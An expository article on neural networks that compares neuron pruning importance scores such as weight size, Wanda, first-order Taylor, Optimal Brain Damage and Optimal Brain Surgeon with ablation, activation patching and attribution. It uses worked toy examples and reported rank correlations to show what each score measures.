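# Do neuron pruning scores show what a trained network depends on? A comparison with ablation and attribution

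## What does it mean for a network to depend on a neuron?

A neuron importance score is a number used to rank the neurons of a trained neural network by how much they matter. Engineers use these scores to decide which neurons to delete so that the network becomes smaller and takes less computation to run. Interpretability researchers, who study how networks arrive at their outputs, compute very similar numbers and treat them as evidence of what a network relies on. Whether a score made for deleting neurons can also explain a network depends on what "relies on" means. The phrase has at least four meanings, and in practice a network can rely on a neuron in one sense but not in another.

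### Units and the ways to test them

A neural network is a large mathematical function built from simple units called neurons. Each neuron multiplies its inputs by adjustable weights, adds the products and a constant (the bias), and passes the sum through a nonlinear function to produce its activation. Activations vary with the network's input, while the weights stay fixed once training ends. Training adjusts the weights to lower the loss, which measures how far the network's outputs are from the desired ones. The training program chooses the direction of each adjustment by computing the gradient, the set of derivatives that give the rate at which the loss changes with each weight. This calculation, called backpropagation, also gives the derivatives of the loss with respect to activations, which many importance scores use.

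Most language models are transformers. The interpretability survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes the two main components of each transformer layer. Attention heads carry information from one position in the text to another, and multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), which are blocks of neurons, transform each position separately. A head is much bigger than a neuron, but an experimenter can score or remove either. "Unit" means any such part, usually a neuron but sometimes an attention head, a row of a weight matrix or a convolutional filter (a small pattern detector that an image network applies across a whole picture).

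Pruning permanently removes units or individual weights, usually those with the lowest importance scores. Engineers often train the smaller network further to recover lost performance.

In ablation, the experimenter temporarily overwrites a unit's activation while the network runs, so that it no longer carries information about the input. The resulting change in loss or output is called the removal effect. The replacement value, called the baseline, can be zero, the unit's average activation or its activation on another input, and this choice can change the result substantially. *Analyzing biological and artificial neural networks* (Barrett, Morcos and Macke, 2018) connects ablation to neuroscience, where silencing a single cell is technically hard. In an artificial network, researchers can silence any neuron and record how all the others respond.

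Activation patching copies a unit's activation from a run on one input into a run on another. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) gives the example of saving activations from "The Louvre is in" and inserting some of them into a run on "The Colosseum is in". If the model's answer moves from Rome towards Paris, the patched units are involved in processing the landmark. They may play no part in processing the sentence's grammar or language, since both prompts share those.

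Attribution divides an output among the units, usually using gradients, without removing each unit in turn. It takes little compute because one backward pass can score every unit. It is also indirect, and Barez and colleagues recommend checking attribution scores against measured interventions, by their size or by rank correlation (agreement between two orderings: 1 if identical, 0 if unrelated, -1 if reversed).

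### One measure for two purposes

Both uses of importance scores, trimming a network and understanding it, go back to *Skeletonization* (1988). In that paper, Mozer and Smolensky likened the inside of a network to "a big pile of goo" and proposed a measure of each unit's relevance. They wanted to build smaller networks that generalise better and to describe a network's behaviour by a few rules. For that second purpose, they wrote, one may prefer a simple network that is right in 95% of cases to a complex one that is always right.

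The obvious evidence of a unit's importance is the size of its outgoing weights, and Mozer and Smolensky gave four reasons to distrust it:

- The effects of several large weights may cancel each other out.
- The units that receive the signal may already be near saturation, the flat end of their nonlinear function, where even a large input hardly moves them.
- Those receiving units may themselves have small outgoing weights, so that the signal dies one layer later.
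- The unit's activity may be more or less constant, in which case a bias on the next layer could replace it.

What one wants to know instead, they argued, is how well the network does with the unit and without it. They defined the relevance of unit *i* as

ρᵢ = E(without unit *i*) − E(with unit *i*),

where E is the network's error on its training set. A large positive value means that removal does a lot of harm. In current terms ρ is a removal effect with a baseline of zero, taken over the training data. It is expensive: a network with *n* units and *p* training patterns needs on the order of *n* × *p* presentations to score every unit once.

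To avoid that cost Mozer and Smolensky imagined a gate αᵢ on each unit, a number that multiplies the unit's activity oᵢ on its way to the next layer. Unit *j* in that layer then computes

oⱼ = f(Σᵢ wⱼᵢ αᵢ oᵢ),

with wⱼᵢ the weight from *i* to *j* and f the nonlinear function. A gate of 1 leaves the unit as it is and a gate of 0 silences it, so ρᵢ equals the error at αᵢ = 0 minus the error at αᵢ = 1. (Researchers now call a list of such gates, one for each unit, a mask.) The derivative of the error at αᵢ = 1 gives the effect of closing the gate by a tiny amount. If the error followed a straight line all the way from 1 down to 0, that slope would also give the effect of closing it completely:

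ρᵢ ≈ −∂E/∂αᵢ, evaluated at αᵢ = 1.

The gates always stay at 1, so they are needed only to derive a formula and never have to be built. By the chain rule, the derivative of the error with respect to a gate equals the unit's activation multiplied by the derivative of the error with respect to that activation. Backpropagation computes this product for all units together. The product, called gradient times activation, is still in use. In *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, Yavuz (2026) uses it to rank the neurons of small language models, replacing the error with the model's preference for the right answer, and then measures the effects of real interventions.

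Mozer and Smolensky tested the straight-line assumption on a tiny network with four inputs, one hidden unit (a unit between input and output) and one output. They built ten training patterns in which input A predicted the output perfectly and the other three inputs predicted it less well or not at all. They averaged the results over 100 training runs.

| Input | Correlation with output | Weight to hidden unit | Exact relevance ρ | Derivative estimate |
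|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.0 | 3.15 | 5.36 | 0.46 |
| B | 0.6 | 1.23 | under 0.1 | −0.03 |
| C | 0.2 | 0.83 | under 0.1 | 0.01 |
| D | 0.0 | −0.01 | 0.00 | −0.02 |

The network needs only A, but its weights follow the correlations in the training set, and B's weight is more than a third the size of A's even though removing B does almost no harm. The derivative identifies A as clearly as the exact measure does, but its value for A is less than a tenth of the true one. It also ranks B below D, but both values are so close to zero that their order means little. Saturation probably explains part of the shortfall. A trained output sits on the flat part of its curve, where the slope is small, while removing A entirely moves it across the steep middle. In *Neural Smithing*, a textbook that covers skeletonization alongside later pruning criteria, Reed and Marks (1999) make the same objection to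 two of the later criteria, because deleting a weight is not necessarily a small change.

A second toy problem showed that the derivative can also rank units in the wrong order. The output should be on when inputs A and B are both on, and also, as an exception, when all four inputs are off. Networks with two hidden units learned the rule in one unit and the exception in the other. The rule unit accounts for fifteen of the sixteen possible inputs, and the exception unit for one. Mozer and Smolensky computed their measure from a linear error, the absolute distance between output and target, and it ranked the rule unit higher, with a mean relevance of 1.49 against 0.17. With the quadratic error used to train the networks, the ranking reversed, with scores of 0.029 for the rule unit and 0.033 for the exception unit.

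This happens because the derivative of a squared distance shrinks as the distance shrinks. When the output matches the target exactly, the derivative is zero for every unit, however much damage removing that unit would do. The derivative of an absolute distance stays the same size as the output approaches the target. The network always learned the exceptional pattern last, so that pattern had the most error left and dominated the score based on squared distance. An importance score can therefore depend on both what the unit does and how well the network has learned each example.

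Segee and Carter (1991) soon questioned whether the extra computation was worth it. In *Fault Tolerance of Pruned Multilayer Networks*, they trained networks of 150 to 250 weights to reproduce a sine wave, some with skeletonization and some without. They found that the derivative tracked a unit's true relevance, but so did the size of the unit's weights. They wrote that units with low relevance and large weights were possible but did not seem to occur in practice. However, their networks had a single input, so they could not contain partly redundant inputs like B and C in the table above, the case in which weight size was misleading. Mozer and Smolensky's four reasons explain why weight size can be a poor measure of relevance, but how often it is depends on the task.

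### Four questions behind one word

Suppose two neurons, each with an activation of 1, feed a unit that outputs their sum, capped at 1. Setting either neuron to zero leaves the output at 1, so neither is necessary. Silencing everything except one of them also leaves the output at 1, so each is sufficient. If we divide the output between them, symmetry gives each a half. If someone deleted both and retrained the network, a third neuron might or might not take over, and no measurement on the present network can determine whether it would. Each neuron therefore scores zero for necessity, one for sufficiency and a half for its share of the output, but has no score yet for whether the network could replace it through retraining.

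A unit, or a set of units, is necessary for a behaviour if the behaviour is lost without it. Barez and colleagues measure this as the fraction of the intact network's performance that is lost when the set is ablated. Mozer and Smolensky's ρ also measures necessity, but for one unit at a time. Testing single units can miss redundancy, because when several units can do the same work, losing one changes little. A strong effect from changing a group doesn't show how many of its members were needed. Yavuz changed a language model's answer to a question about *The Lion King* from "Scar" to "Simba" by patching 12 neurons, and then found subsets of four that did the same.

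*Is it sufficient, together with others?* Here the experimenter ablates everything outside a chosen set and measures how much of the behaviour survives. Necessity does not imply sufficiency, nor the reverse. Heimersheim and Nanda make the point with logic gates. If a component fires only when A and B are both active, each of the two is necessary and neither is enough. If it fires when either is active, each is enough and neither is necessary. (Their own test of sufficiency is a little different: they patch a unit's normal activation into a run on a corrupted input and see whether the behaviour returns.)

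Tests of sufficiency in real networks rarely silence everything outside the set of neurons being tested. *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models* (2026) silences all MLP neurons in certain layers except a few that are always on and a small community, such as six neurons that make the model follow "an" with a word that starts with a vowel. The other layers keep running. The community is therefore shown to be sufficient only in combination with the parts of the network left running. For that reason, the paper also tests what happens when the community is silenced too. If the model's prediction survived, the partly silenced layers would not matter for the prompt, and any set of neurons in them would pass as sufficient.

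Attribution estimates how much a neuron contributed to the output on a single input, whereas ρ is a total over a training set. The exception unit has a relevance of only 0.17 because it serves one input in sixteen, but the network needs it to get that input right. In *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) warn that an average effect over a set of prompts does not justify a claim about what would have happened on a particular prompt. They ask researchers to state in advance which quantity a method is meant to estimate. A neuron's contribution also differs from the effect of removing it on the same input. In the capped sum example, the two removal effects add up to zero, although there is an output of 1 to account for.

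*Could the network relearn without it?* Mozer and Smolensky retrained their networks after every cut, so their final pruned networks bear on this question more than on the other three. The networks recovered easily. One task was to learn a logic circuit that uses two inputs to select one of four others. They trained 100 networks with eight hidden units on this task and trimmed each to four. All 100 still solved it, while 17% of the networks that started with four hidden units failed. Networks often met the performance criterion after losing a unit even before any retraining, which suggests that they had not spread the solution over all their units.

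A network can rely heavily on a feature even if it could easily relearn to work without it, as another of their tasks shows. In that task, the network had to sort pictures of trains into two classes by seven features. Either of two separate pairs of features was enough, so no single feature was indispensable. The trained network still used nearly all seven, because six of them correlated partly with the answer. After trimming and retraining, each of 100 networks ended with one of the two sufficient pairs.

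Something similar happens in language models. *Large Language Models Relearn Removed Concepts* (2024) describes an experiment that pruned the neurons in a small model that responded most to location names, then retrained the model. Neurons in the middle layers then represented location names more strongly than before. This recovery cannot show that the pruned neurons were unused, because other neurons changed to take over their function.

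## How do pruning methods score a neuron, and do the scores predict the damage from removing it?

Mozer and Smolensky's toy networks were small enough to measure the effect of removing each unit directly. This takes much more computation for VGG-16, a 2014 image network with 4,224 feature maps (the outputs of single convolutional filters across a whole picture), or for a small language model with 250,880 MLP neurons. Pruning methods therefore rank units by scores that can be computed for all units in one or a few runs of the network. Some scores use only the weights, some also use the activations, and others use derivatives to estimate how removing a unit would change the loss. Researchers have compared several of these scores with the exact effects of removal, and the agreement ranges from nearly perfect to none, depending on the score, the network and the details of the calculation.

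### Scores from weights and activations

The score that takes the least computation is the size of a unit's weights. *Pruning Convolutional Neural Networks for Resource Efficient Inference* (Molchanov, Tyree and colleagues, 2016) computes it for a convolutional filter as the mean of its squared weights. The score uses no data, so it cannot reflect how strongly the unit responds to real inputs or what later layers do with the response. It also depends heavily on how one summarises the weights. *Fragile Knowledge, Robust Instruction-Following* (2025) compares four scores computed from the same incoming weights in Llama-3.2-1B, a small language model from Meta. For three of the four, including the usual norm of the weights, removing the lowest-scoring 10% of neurons raised perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, by two to three orders of magnitude. Pruning by the fourth score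 did far less damage.

Activation scores require running the network on sample inputs, but no labels. The score is the mean or standard deviation of each neuron's activation, or how often the activation is zero. The reasoning is that a neuron that hardly responds cannot matter much. However, a very active neuron may also matter little if its outgoing weights are tiny.

Wanda, a 2023 method for language models whose name stands for "pruning by weights and activations", combines the two. *Bielik-Minitron-7B* (2026), which describes the compression of a Polish language model, gives the score of a single weight as

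Sᵢⱼ = |wᵢⱼ| · ‖xⱼ‖₂,

where wᵢⱼ is the weight from input *j* to output *i*, and ‖xⱼ‖₂ is the square root of the sum of squares of input *j* over a small calibration set (a sample of text used only for scoring). Each weight competes only with the other weights that feed the same output. The motive is that a few activations in large language models are consistently much bigger than the rest, so a small weight on one of them can do more than a large weight elsewhere. Wanda needs no gradients and, as *On the transferability of Sparse Autoencoders for interpreting compressed models* (2025) notes, only one forward pass.

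The Wanda score Sᵢⱼ measures how much removing the weight wᵢⱼ changes the input to unit *i*. The removal subtracts wᵢⱼxⱼ from that input, and the sum of the squared changes over the calibration set is Sᵢⱼ². The score does not measure whether the change affects the loss. *Scalpel and Brush* (2026) adapts the score to whole neurons by multiplying the root mean square of a neuron's activation by the norm of its weight vector.

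The Wanda score also counts an input's mean. If the next layer's bias can adjust to replace that mean, the remaining disturbance depends on the input's standard deviation rather than its norm. *STADE* (Stubbemann, 2025) identifies a common setting in which Wanda is the optimal score and proposes a score based on the standard deviation for other settings. Choosing between the two scores resembles choosing a baseline in ablation, because the norm measures the disturbance from setting an input to zero and the standard deviation measures that from setting it to its mean.

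### Scores from the slope and curvature of the loss

To predict the change in loss, a score has to include what happens after the next layer. Derivatives do this cheaply, but they describe only the neighbourhood of the trained network. Take the gate that Mozer and Smolensky imagined on each unit, call its setting *m*, and let the loss as it closes from 1 to 0 be

L(m) = 4(1 − m)².

The loss is 0 with the gate open (m = 1) and 4 with the gate closed (m = 0), so removing the neuron raises the loss by 4. The slope is −8(1 − m), which is 0 at m = 1, so the first-order estimate of the increase is 0. The second derivative is 8 everywhere. A second-order estimate adds half the second derivative times the squared distance, which gives ½ × 8 × 1² = 4. This is exactly right because the loss is quadratic. If the loss were 4(1 − m)⁴, removal would still raise it by 4, but both estimates would be 0.

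A slope of zero is normal in a well-trained network. Closing a gate slightly has the same effect as shrinking all the unit's outgoing weights by the same fraction. Further training would shrink or grow those weights if doing so lowered the loss, so once training has fully converged, the average slope is zero for every unit. The problem Mozer and Smolensky had with their quadratic error is one case of this.

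Yann LeCun, John Denker and Sara Solla responded in 1989 with Optimal Brain Damage (OBD), which drops the slope and keeps the curvature. Reed and Marks derive the score from the second-order expansion of the loss. If each weight wᵢ changes by δwᵢ, the loss changes by approximately

δL ≈ Σᵢ gᵢ δwᵢ + ½ Σᵢ Σⱼ hᵢⱼ δwᵢ δwⱼ,

where gᵢ is the slope with respect to weight *i* and the hᵢⱼ are the second derivatives, which together form a matrix called the Hessian. OBD takes the slopes to be zero and ignores every hᵢⱼ that links two different weights. Deleting weight *k* means δwₖ = −wₖ, which leaves the score

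sₖ = ½ hₖₖ wₖ².

A large weight gets a low OBD score if changing it barely affects the loss. Computing the score requires inputs with their correct outputs, and second derivatives are awkward to compute in modern software. In the 2016 experiments, computing OBD scores took 30 times as long as computing first-order ones.

Molchanov and colleagues kept the first-order term and took absolute values. Their Taylor score, named after the Taylor expansion behind it, is the average over training examples of

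|a · ∂L/∂a|,

where *a* is the unit's activation. (For a feature map they first average the product over all positions in the picture.) Apart from the absolute value, this is gradient times activation, which interpretability researchers use as an attribution.

The score has to take the absolute value of each example's slope before averaging. Suppose the loss in the gate example is an average over two images, with losses of 4(1 − m)² + 2(1 − m) and 4(1 − m)² − 2(1 − m), apart from a constant. Their slopes at m = 1 are −2 and +2, which average to 0, while their absolute values average to 2. As training converges, the slopes cancel out across examples but still vary from one example to another. For normally distributed slopes with mean zero, the average absolute value is √(2/π), or about 0.8, times the standard deviation.

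The result of 2 does not estimate the increase in loss from removing the unit, which is 4. The average absolute slope also doesn't have to follow the average change in loss. A unit that helps on half the images and does equal harm on the other half can have large slopes on every image, even though removing it leaves the average loss unchanged. Still, there is a reason to expect some agreement. *Importance Estimation for Neural Network Pruning* (Molchanov, Mallya and colleagues, 2019) squares the slopes before averaging them and relates the result to the Fisher information, a statistical measure that equals the average curvature of the loss when a model fits its data well. For such a model, the spread of the slopes carries much the same information as OBD's second derivative and takes less computation.

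Absolute values also discard the direction of the effect, which matters for some purposes. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) describes a pruning method that selects weights by a signed score, because it should target only weights whose removal would suppress an unwanted behaviour. It then uses an unsigned score to protect other behaviours, because a large change in either direction would be unwelcome.

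### Scores that let the other weights adjust

OBD estimates the effect of deleting a weight while all the others stay as they are, which is also what ablation measures. Optimal Brain Surgeon (OBS), which Babak Hassibi and David Stork published in 1992, estimates the loss after the other weights have changed to make up for the deletion. In Reed and Marks's account, the method looks for the change to the whole set of weights that sets weight *q* to zero and raises the loss least. The smallest possible increase is

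L_q = w_q² / (2 [H⁻¹]_qq),

where H⁻¹ is the inverse of the Hessian, and the same calculation gives the new values of the other weights.

OBD and OBS can give very different scores. Suppose two weights both equal 1 and their inputs nearly always rise and fall together. The second derivative of the error is 1 for each weight, and the mixed second derivative is 0.9. OBD scores each weight at 0.5, which is the true increase in error from deleting one and leaving the other unchanged. OBS scores each at 0.095 because it also raises the remaining weight from 1 to 1.9. A low OBS score therefore doesn't show that the trained network makes little use of a weight, since another weight may be able to compensate for its removal. The OBS score partly addresses the question about relearning, but it reflects a single calculated adjustment rather than further training.

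OBS takes a lot of computation because even a network with 671 weights has a Hessian of about 450,000 entries. *Subspace Node Pruning* (Offergeld, Chidiac and colleagues, 2024) works with whole units and shows that activation scores, the neuron form of Wanda and both kinds of derivative score can all be written as a unit's squared activity weighted by a sensitivity. The sensitivity is 1 for a plain activation score, the squared norm of the outgoing weights for Wanda, and a derivative of the loss for the other two. Because other units can compensate for a removed one, the method replaces each unit's activity with the part that no weighted sum of the other units in the layer can reproduce. A very active unit that duplicates others in its layer then scores close to zero.

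| Score | Formula | What it needs | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight size | mean of w² | nothing but the weights | activations and all later layers |
| Mean activation | mean of a | inputs | outgoing weights and the loss |
| Wanda | size of w × norm of x | inputs | everything after the next layer |
| First-order Taylor | mean absolute value of a · ∂L/∂a | inputs, correct outputs and a backward pass | direction of the effect, interactions between units |
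| OBD | ½ hₖₖ wₖ² | inputs, correct outputs and second derivatives | slope, interactions between weights |
| OBS | w_q² / (2 [H⁻¹]_qq) | the same, with the whole inverse Hessian | slope, and the cost if nothing adjusts |

### Tests against exact removal in image networks

In 2016, Molchanov and colleagues removed each feature map of a trained network in turn and ranked the maps by the change in training loss, a ranking they called the oracle. They used VGG-16 and the older AlexNet, which they had trained further to recognise 200 species of birds or 102 kinds of flowers. They also tested AlexNet on a sample of 5,000 pictures from ImageNet, a large collection of photographs.

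Removing some feature maps lowered the loss, so it was unclear whether such units should count as unimportant. When VGG-16 was pruned without retraining, removing the units with the smallest absolute effect on the loss preserved accuracy better than removing those with the lowest signed effect. The oracle therefore ranks units by the absolute change in loss. Some recent work prunes using this measured change instead of an estimate. *On the creation of narrow AI* (2025) scores units by the absolute change in average loss and measures it directly where feasible.

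The table gives rank correlations with the oracle. In each cell, the first number is the average correlation within single layers, and the second is the correlation across all layers together. For the second number, each layer's scores were first rescaled to a common size, except for OBD, whose scores were left unscaled.

| Network and data | Weight size | Mean activation | OBD | Taylor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
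| AlexNet, flowers | 0.17 / 0.13 | 0.65 / 0.63 | 0.64 / 0.68 | 0.77 / 0.75 |
| AlexNet, birds | 0.36 / 0.23 | 0.57 / 0.54 | 0.54 / 0.61 | 0.81 / 0.78 |
| VGG-16, flowers | 0.19 / 0.28 | 0.51 / 0.66 | 0.21 / 0.28 | 0.60 / 0.70 |
| VGG-16, birds | 0.27 / 0.33 | 0.56 / 0.64 | 0.59 / 0.65 | 0.73 / 0.73 |
| AlexNet, ImageNet | 0.57 / 0.44 | 0.09 / 0.10 | 0.58 / 0.72 | 0.58 / 0.55 |

The ranking of the methods changes with the data, even for the same type of network. The Taylor score does best on birds and flowers, and weight size does poorly. On ImageNet, weight size is as good as the Taylor score within layers, and mean activation is almost useless. Without the rescaling, the Taylor score's correlation across layers falls to between 0.02 and 0.37, so its raw values cannot be used to compare the importance of units in early and late layers. The agreement also varies with depth. In the bird version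 of VGG-16, it is 0.95 in the first layer and 0.54 in the eighth.

Molchanov and colleagues (2019) reported much higher correlations on newer networks. The oracle was now the squared change in loss after setting each filter to zero. Their best practical score was the squared slope at a gate placed just after batch normalisation, which standardises the mean and spread of each filter's output and then applies a learned scale and shift. They tested three networks on a few thousand ImageNet pictures. Each cell again gives the correlation within layers, followed by the correlation across layers.

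| Network | Squared slope at gate | Weight size | 2016 Taylor score |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-101 | 0.87 / 0.97 | 0.65 / 0.59 | 0.59 / 0.29 |
| VGG11-BN | 0.97 / 1.00 | 0.60 / 0.81 | 0.58 / 0.97 |
| DenseNet-201 | 0.85 / 0.93 | 0.74 / 0.30 | 0.70 / 0.47 |

The paper's main claim, a correlation above 93%, is measured across layers. This correlation can be high simply because a score separates important layers from unimportant ones. In VGG11-BN, the 2016 Taylor score reaches 0.97 across layers but only 0.58 within them. The within-layer correlation is more relevant for judging which of two neurons in the same layer matters more, and the new score still does well on it, at 0.85 to 0.97.

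Its success depends on where the gate sits. A smaller test used ResNet-18 with CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. Moving the gate from just after a batch normalisation step to just before it cut the correlation for the affected filters from 0.96 to 0.28. This is probably because batch normalisation, in its training mode, cancels small changes in the scale of its input. Closing the gate by 1% then has almost no effect, so the slope is close to zero, even though closing the gate completely still removes the signal.

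The same test shows that a good correlation does not guarantee good pruning. OBD had a rank correlation of 0.90 with the oracle across layers, but it pruned ResNet-18 poorly. Molchanov and colleagues squared the OBD scores to compare them with the squared oracle, but pruning uses the signed scores. OBD assumes that training has reached a minimum, where none of the second derivatives it uses are negative. In practice some were negative, and OBD removed the corresponding units first, however large their effect.

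Sun, Fang and colleagues (2025) found much weaker agreement in *Optimal Brain Apoptosis*. They silenced neurons one at a time in part of ResNet32, using CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with a hundred classes. Within layers, the rank correlations for weight size, first-order Taylor, OBD and OBS were between 0.27 and 0.41. Their own score, which includes the interactions between weights that OBD ignores, reached only 0.44 and 0.42 on the two datasets. Across layers, the Taylor score's correlation on CIFAR-100 ranged from −0.16 to 0.46, depending on how they rescaled the scores. They calculated each neuron's score by adding up the scores of its individual weights, without a gate after batch normalisation, which may partly explain the weaker agreement. The low correlations for OBS are less surprising, because it predicts the loss after compensation, which the test did not include.

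Sun and colleagues also removed individual weights from a smaller network, where weight size did far better than the derivative scores. Removing a tenth of the weights by size left accuracy almost unchanged at 90.7%, while removing a tenth by the Taylor or OBD score reduced it to about 10%, which is chance for ten classes. Some weights were hard to judge because their gradients were zero, so Sun and colleagues added weight size to their own score. Its good results in this test therefore do not come from derivatives alone.

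A neuron's incoming weights may hold useful information beyond their size. In *Ablation Studies in Artificial Neural Networks*, Meyes, Lu and colleagues (2019) trained a small network with hidden layers of 20 and 10 units to recognise handwritten digits with 94.6% accuracy. They then silenced each unit in the first hidden layer by setting its incoming weights to zero. Silencing the most important unit lowered accuracy by 44.5 percentage points, while silencing one of the least important lowered it by 1.4. To predict the damage, they used the p-value of a standard statistical test to measure how far the distribution of a unit's incoming weights had moved from its random starting point during training. The distributions for four units had hardly changed, and these were the units whose removal did little harm. The trend held across the 400 first-layer units of 20 further networks.

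This measure needs only the weights before and after training, not test data. But it can fail if training rearranges a unit's weights without changing their overall distribution. The evidence also comes from networks so small that a single unit can account for almost half the accuracy.

### Tests in language models

Fewer tests of this kind have been done in language models, and their results are less encouraging. *The Fragility of Reasoning-Importance Attribution for Pruning Language Models* (Mishra, 2026) studied a 1.5-billion-parameter model that writes out its reasoning before it answers. For single MLP neurons, a gradient-based estimate of the effect of ablation had a rank correlation of 0.65 with the actual effect. That was too low to pass the paper's check for individual neurons, so Mishra reported results only for groups.

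Better estimates might not have helped, because removing a single neuron typically changed the loss by only 0.000024. That is below the measurement floor of 0.0001, which Mishra found by applying a sham disturbance the size of a rounding error. Mishra also ranked the neurons separately on two halves of the calibration data. The two rankings had a correlation of 0.06 for single neurons, 0.37 for groups of 30 and 0.78 for groups of 100. If the ranking changes with the sample of text, no score can predict it reliably. The image networks in the earlier tests had far fewer units, and each unit probably contributed more to the output.

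Attention heads are large enough to measure one by one, so Mishra replaced each head's output with its average and ranked the model's 336 heads by how much the loss on the reasoning text rose. The full model solved 63% of school mathematics problems. It solved about half as many after the 40 lowest-ranked heads were removed, but only 1.2% of the problems when the 40 heads were chosen by weight size instead. This experiment tests pruning and does not directly correlate weight size with the damage from removing each head, but it suggests that weight size is a poor indicator of which heads this model needs.

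### One unit at a time, with zero in its place

Most of these tests remove one unit, record the damage and put the unit back. A high correlation shows that a score approximates this measurement. Pruning removes many units together, and the total damage may differ from the sum of the damage from single removals. When Molchanov and colleagues pruned ResNet-18 in 2019 without retraining, rankings computed once did clearly worse than rankings updated after every step. This was true even of the oracle, which measures single removals exactly. In the digit network, Meyes and colleagues found that removing some pairs of units together did more damage than the sum of the damage from removing each unit alone.

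The scores also become less accurate as pruning goes on. Reed and Marks plotted OBD scores against the actual change in error in a network with three hidden units. Low scores predicted small changes fairly well at first. After partial pruning the match was worse, even though they had retrained the network and recalculated the scores. Removing some weights with small scores then did much more damage than removing weights with larger scores.

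*Rethinking Layer Relevance in Large Language Models Beyond Cosine Similarity* (2026) describes a similar shift among whole blocks of layers in language models. On one mathematics dataset, a block of moderate importance, measured by the accuracy lost when it was removed, became highly important after later blocks were removed. The similarity between vectors, a measure that takes less compute, stayed nearly constant despite this change.

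Offergeld and colleagues measured how much these interactions can matter by comparing their method with LLM Surgeon, which uses the same curvature estimate and the same kind of compensation but selects units by their individual scores. Removing 10% of the parameters of LLaMA-2 7B in a single step raised perplexity from 5.1 to 5.9 with their method and to 7,237 with LLM Surgeon. When the removal was spread over five steps, with scores recomputed at each, LLM Surgeon did slightly better, with a perplexity of 5.3 against 5.5. Its individual scores were therefore usable for small cuts but badly misleading for a large one.

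The other condition is the baseline, the value to which a removed unit is set. The image tests set units to zero, and the Taylor score estimates the effect of doing so. With a different baseline *b*, the first-order estimate of the change in loss becomes (b − a) · ∂L/∂a, which can rank the units in another order. For example, a neuron with an activation of 5 on every input carries no information about the input, yet setting it to zero may shift every unit that it feeds. If that shift greatly increases the loss, a score that accurately predicts the damage will rank the neuron near the top, even though setting it to its mean would change nothing.

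## What do ablation and activation patching measure?

Ablation measures what happens when a unit is removed, whereas a pruning score only estimates it. The measured effect also depends on the baseline, which is the value that replaces the unit's activation. The less informative of two neurons can look a hundred times more important than the other with one baseline and useless with another.

### Five replacements for one activation

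Suppose two neurons, c and v, determine a network's output:

y = 10c + v.

Neuron c has an activation of 1 on every input. Neuron v is +1 on half of the inputs and −1 on the other half, so y is 11 or 9, and only v differs between inputs. An experimenter ablates each neuron in turn and records the average squared change in y.

Zero ablation sets the activation to 0. Ablating c lowers y by 10 on every input, so the squared change is 100. Ablating v leaves y at 10 on every input, which changes it by 1, so the squared change is 1.

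Mean ablation replaces a unit's activation on every input with its average activation over a dataset. The average of c is 1, so nothing changes. The average of v is 0, so the squared change is 1 again.

Resample ablation replaces a unit's activation with the one it had on another input, picked at random. This leaves c unchanged. For v, the other input gives the same value half the time. The rest of the time it gives the opposite value, which moves y by 2. The squared change in y is therefore 0 or 4, with an average of 2.

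Counterfactual ablation also copies an activation from another input, but the experimenter chooses an input that differs from the original only in the property under study. If v tracks that property, it always flips and the squared change is 4; otherwise the change is 0.

Li and Janson (2024) proposed optimal ablation in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*. It replaces a component's value with the constant that does the least damage. Replacing v with a constant *a* gives an average squared change of 1 + a², which is smallest at a = 0. For c, the best constant is 1, which changes nothing.

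| Replacement | Removing c | Removing v | Removing v if y = 10c + v² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 100 | 1 | 1 |
| Mean | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Resample | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Counterfactual (v flips) | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| Optimal | 0 | 1 | 0 |

In the original network, zero ablation ranks c above v, and every other method ranks v above c. Zero ablation differs because it depends on a unit's mean activation as well as its variation. If a unit with mean μ and standard deviation σ feeds a linear output through a weight w, the average squared change in the output is w²(μ² + σ²) for zero ablation, w²σ² for mean ablation and 2w²σ² for resampling. The scores of Wanda and *STADE* differ in the same way.

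The zero-ablation result is still correct. Neuron c supplies 10 of the output, and an engineer who deletes it will get bad outputs. But a constant could supply the same 10, so the result shows little about how the network distinguishes between inputs.

When later layers are nonlinear, mean ablation can change the output even if the unit's variation across inputs does not affect it. In the last column of the table, v² is 1 on every input, so the output never depends on the sign of v. Mean ablation still changes the output because it sets v to 0, a value that v never takes. Li and Janson show that the mean is the best constant if the output is linear in the unit and the loss is squared error, but language models rarely meet those conditions.

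Researchers have not settled on one baseline. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023) lists interpretability projects that used zeros and others that used means. It prefers activations from other inputs, citing the argument that zeros and means take a network too far from any state it could reach.

### What pruning puts in a neuron's place

Structured pruning, which deletes whole units rather than scattered weights, normally amounts to zero ablation. Deleting a neuron has the same effect on the next layer as setting its activation to 0. The same holds for larger parts of a transformer, because each attention head and each MLP block adds its output to a running total called the residual stream. García-Carrasco, Maté and Trujillo (2024) point out in *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference* that zero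 ablation of a head is equivalent to deleting it, and mean ablation is equivalent to replacing it with a fixed bias. The bias takes very little memory or computation, so an engineer can use either method to prune a head.

They compared the two on GPT-2 small, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019. The model had to predict the last letter of an acronym, such as the "O" in "The Chief Executive Officer (CEO)". Their algorithm starts at the last layer and ablates one component at a time. If the model's predictions barely change, the algorithm permanently deletes the component.

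With zero ablation, the model could shrink by at most about 20% before its accuracy collapsed. With mean ablation, it could shrink by 33%, keeping all its MLP blocks but only two of its 144 attention heads, and still get every validation example right. A model 66% smaller than the original, with three heads and six MLP blocks, reached 83.6% accuracy. García-Carrasco and colleagues think that zeros disturb the layers above, so the algorithm keeps more components than the task needs. Anyone who treated the surviving components as an explanation of the model would therefore get a different explanation from each baseline.

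Some pruning methods do replace a component's output with a constant. Li and Janson describe a group of methods that multiply the output by a learned scale and then add a learned constant. Training pushes the scale towards zero. When the scale reaches zero, only the constant remains, and training has already adjusted it to keep the loss low.

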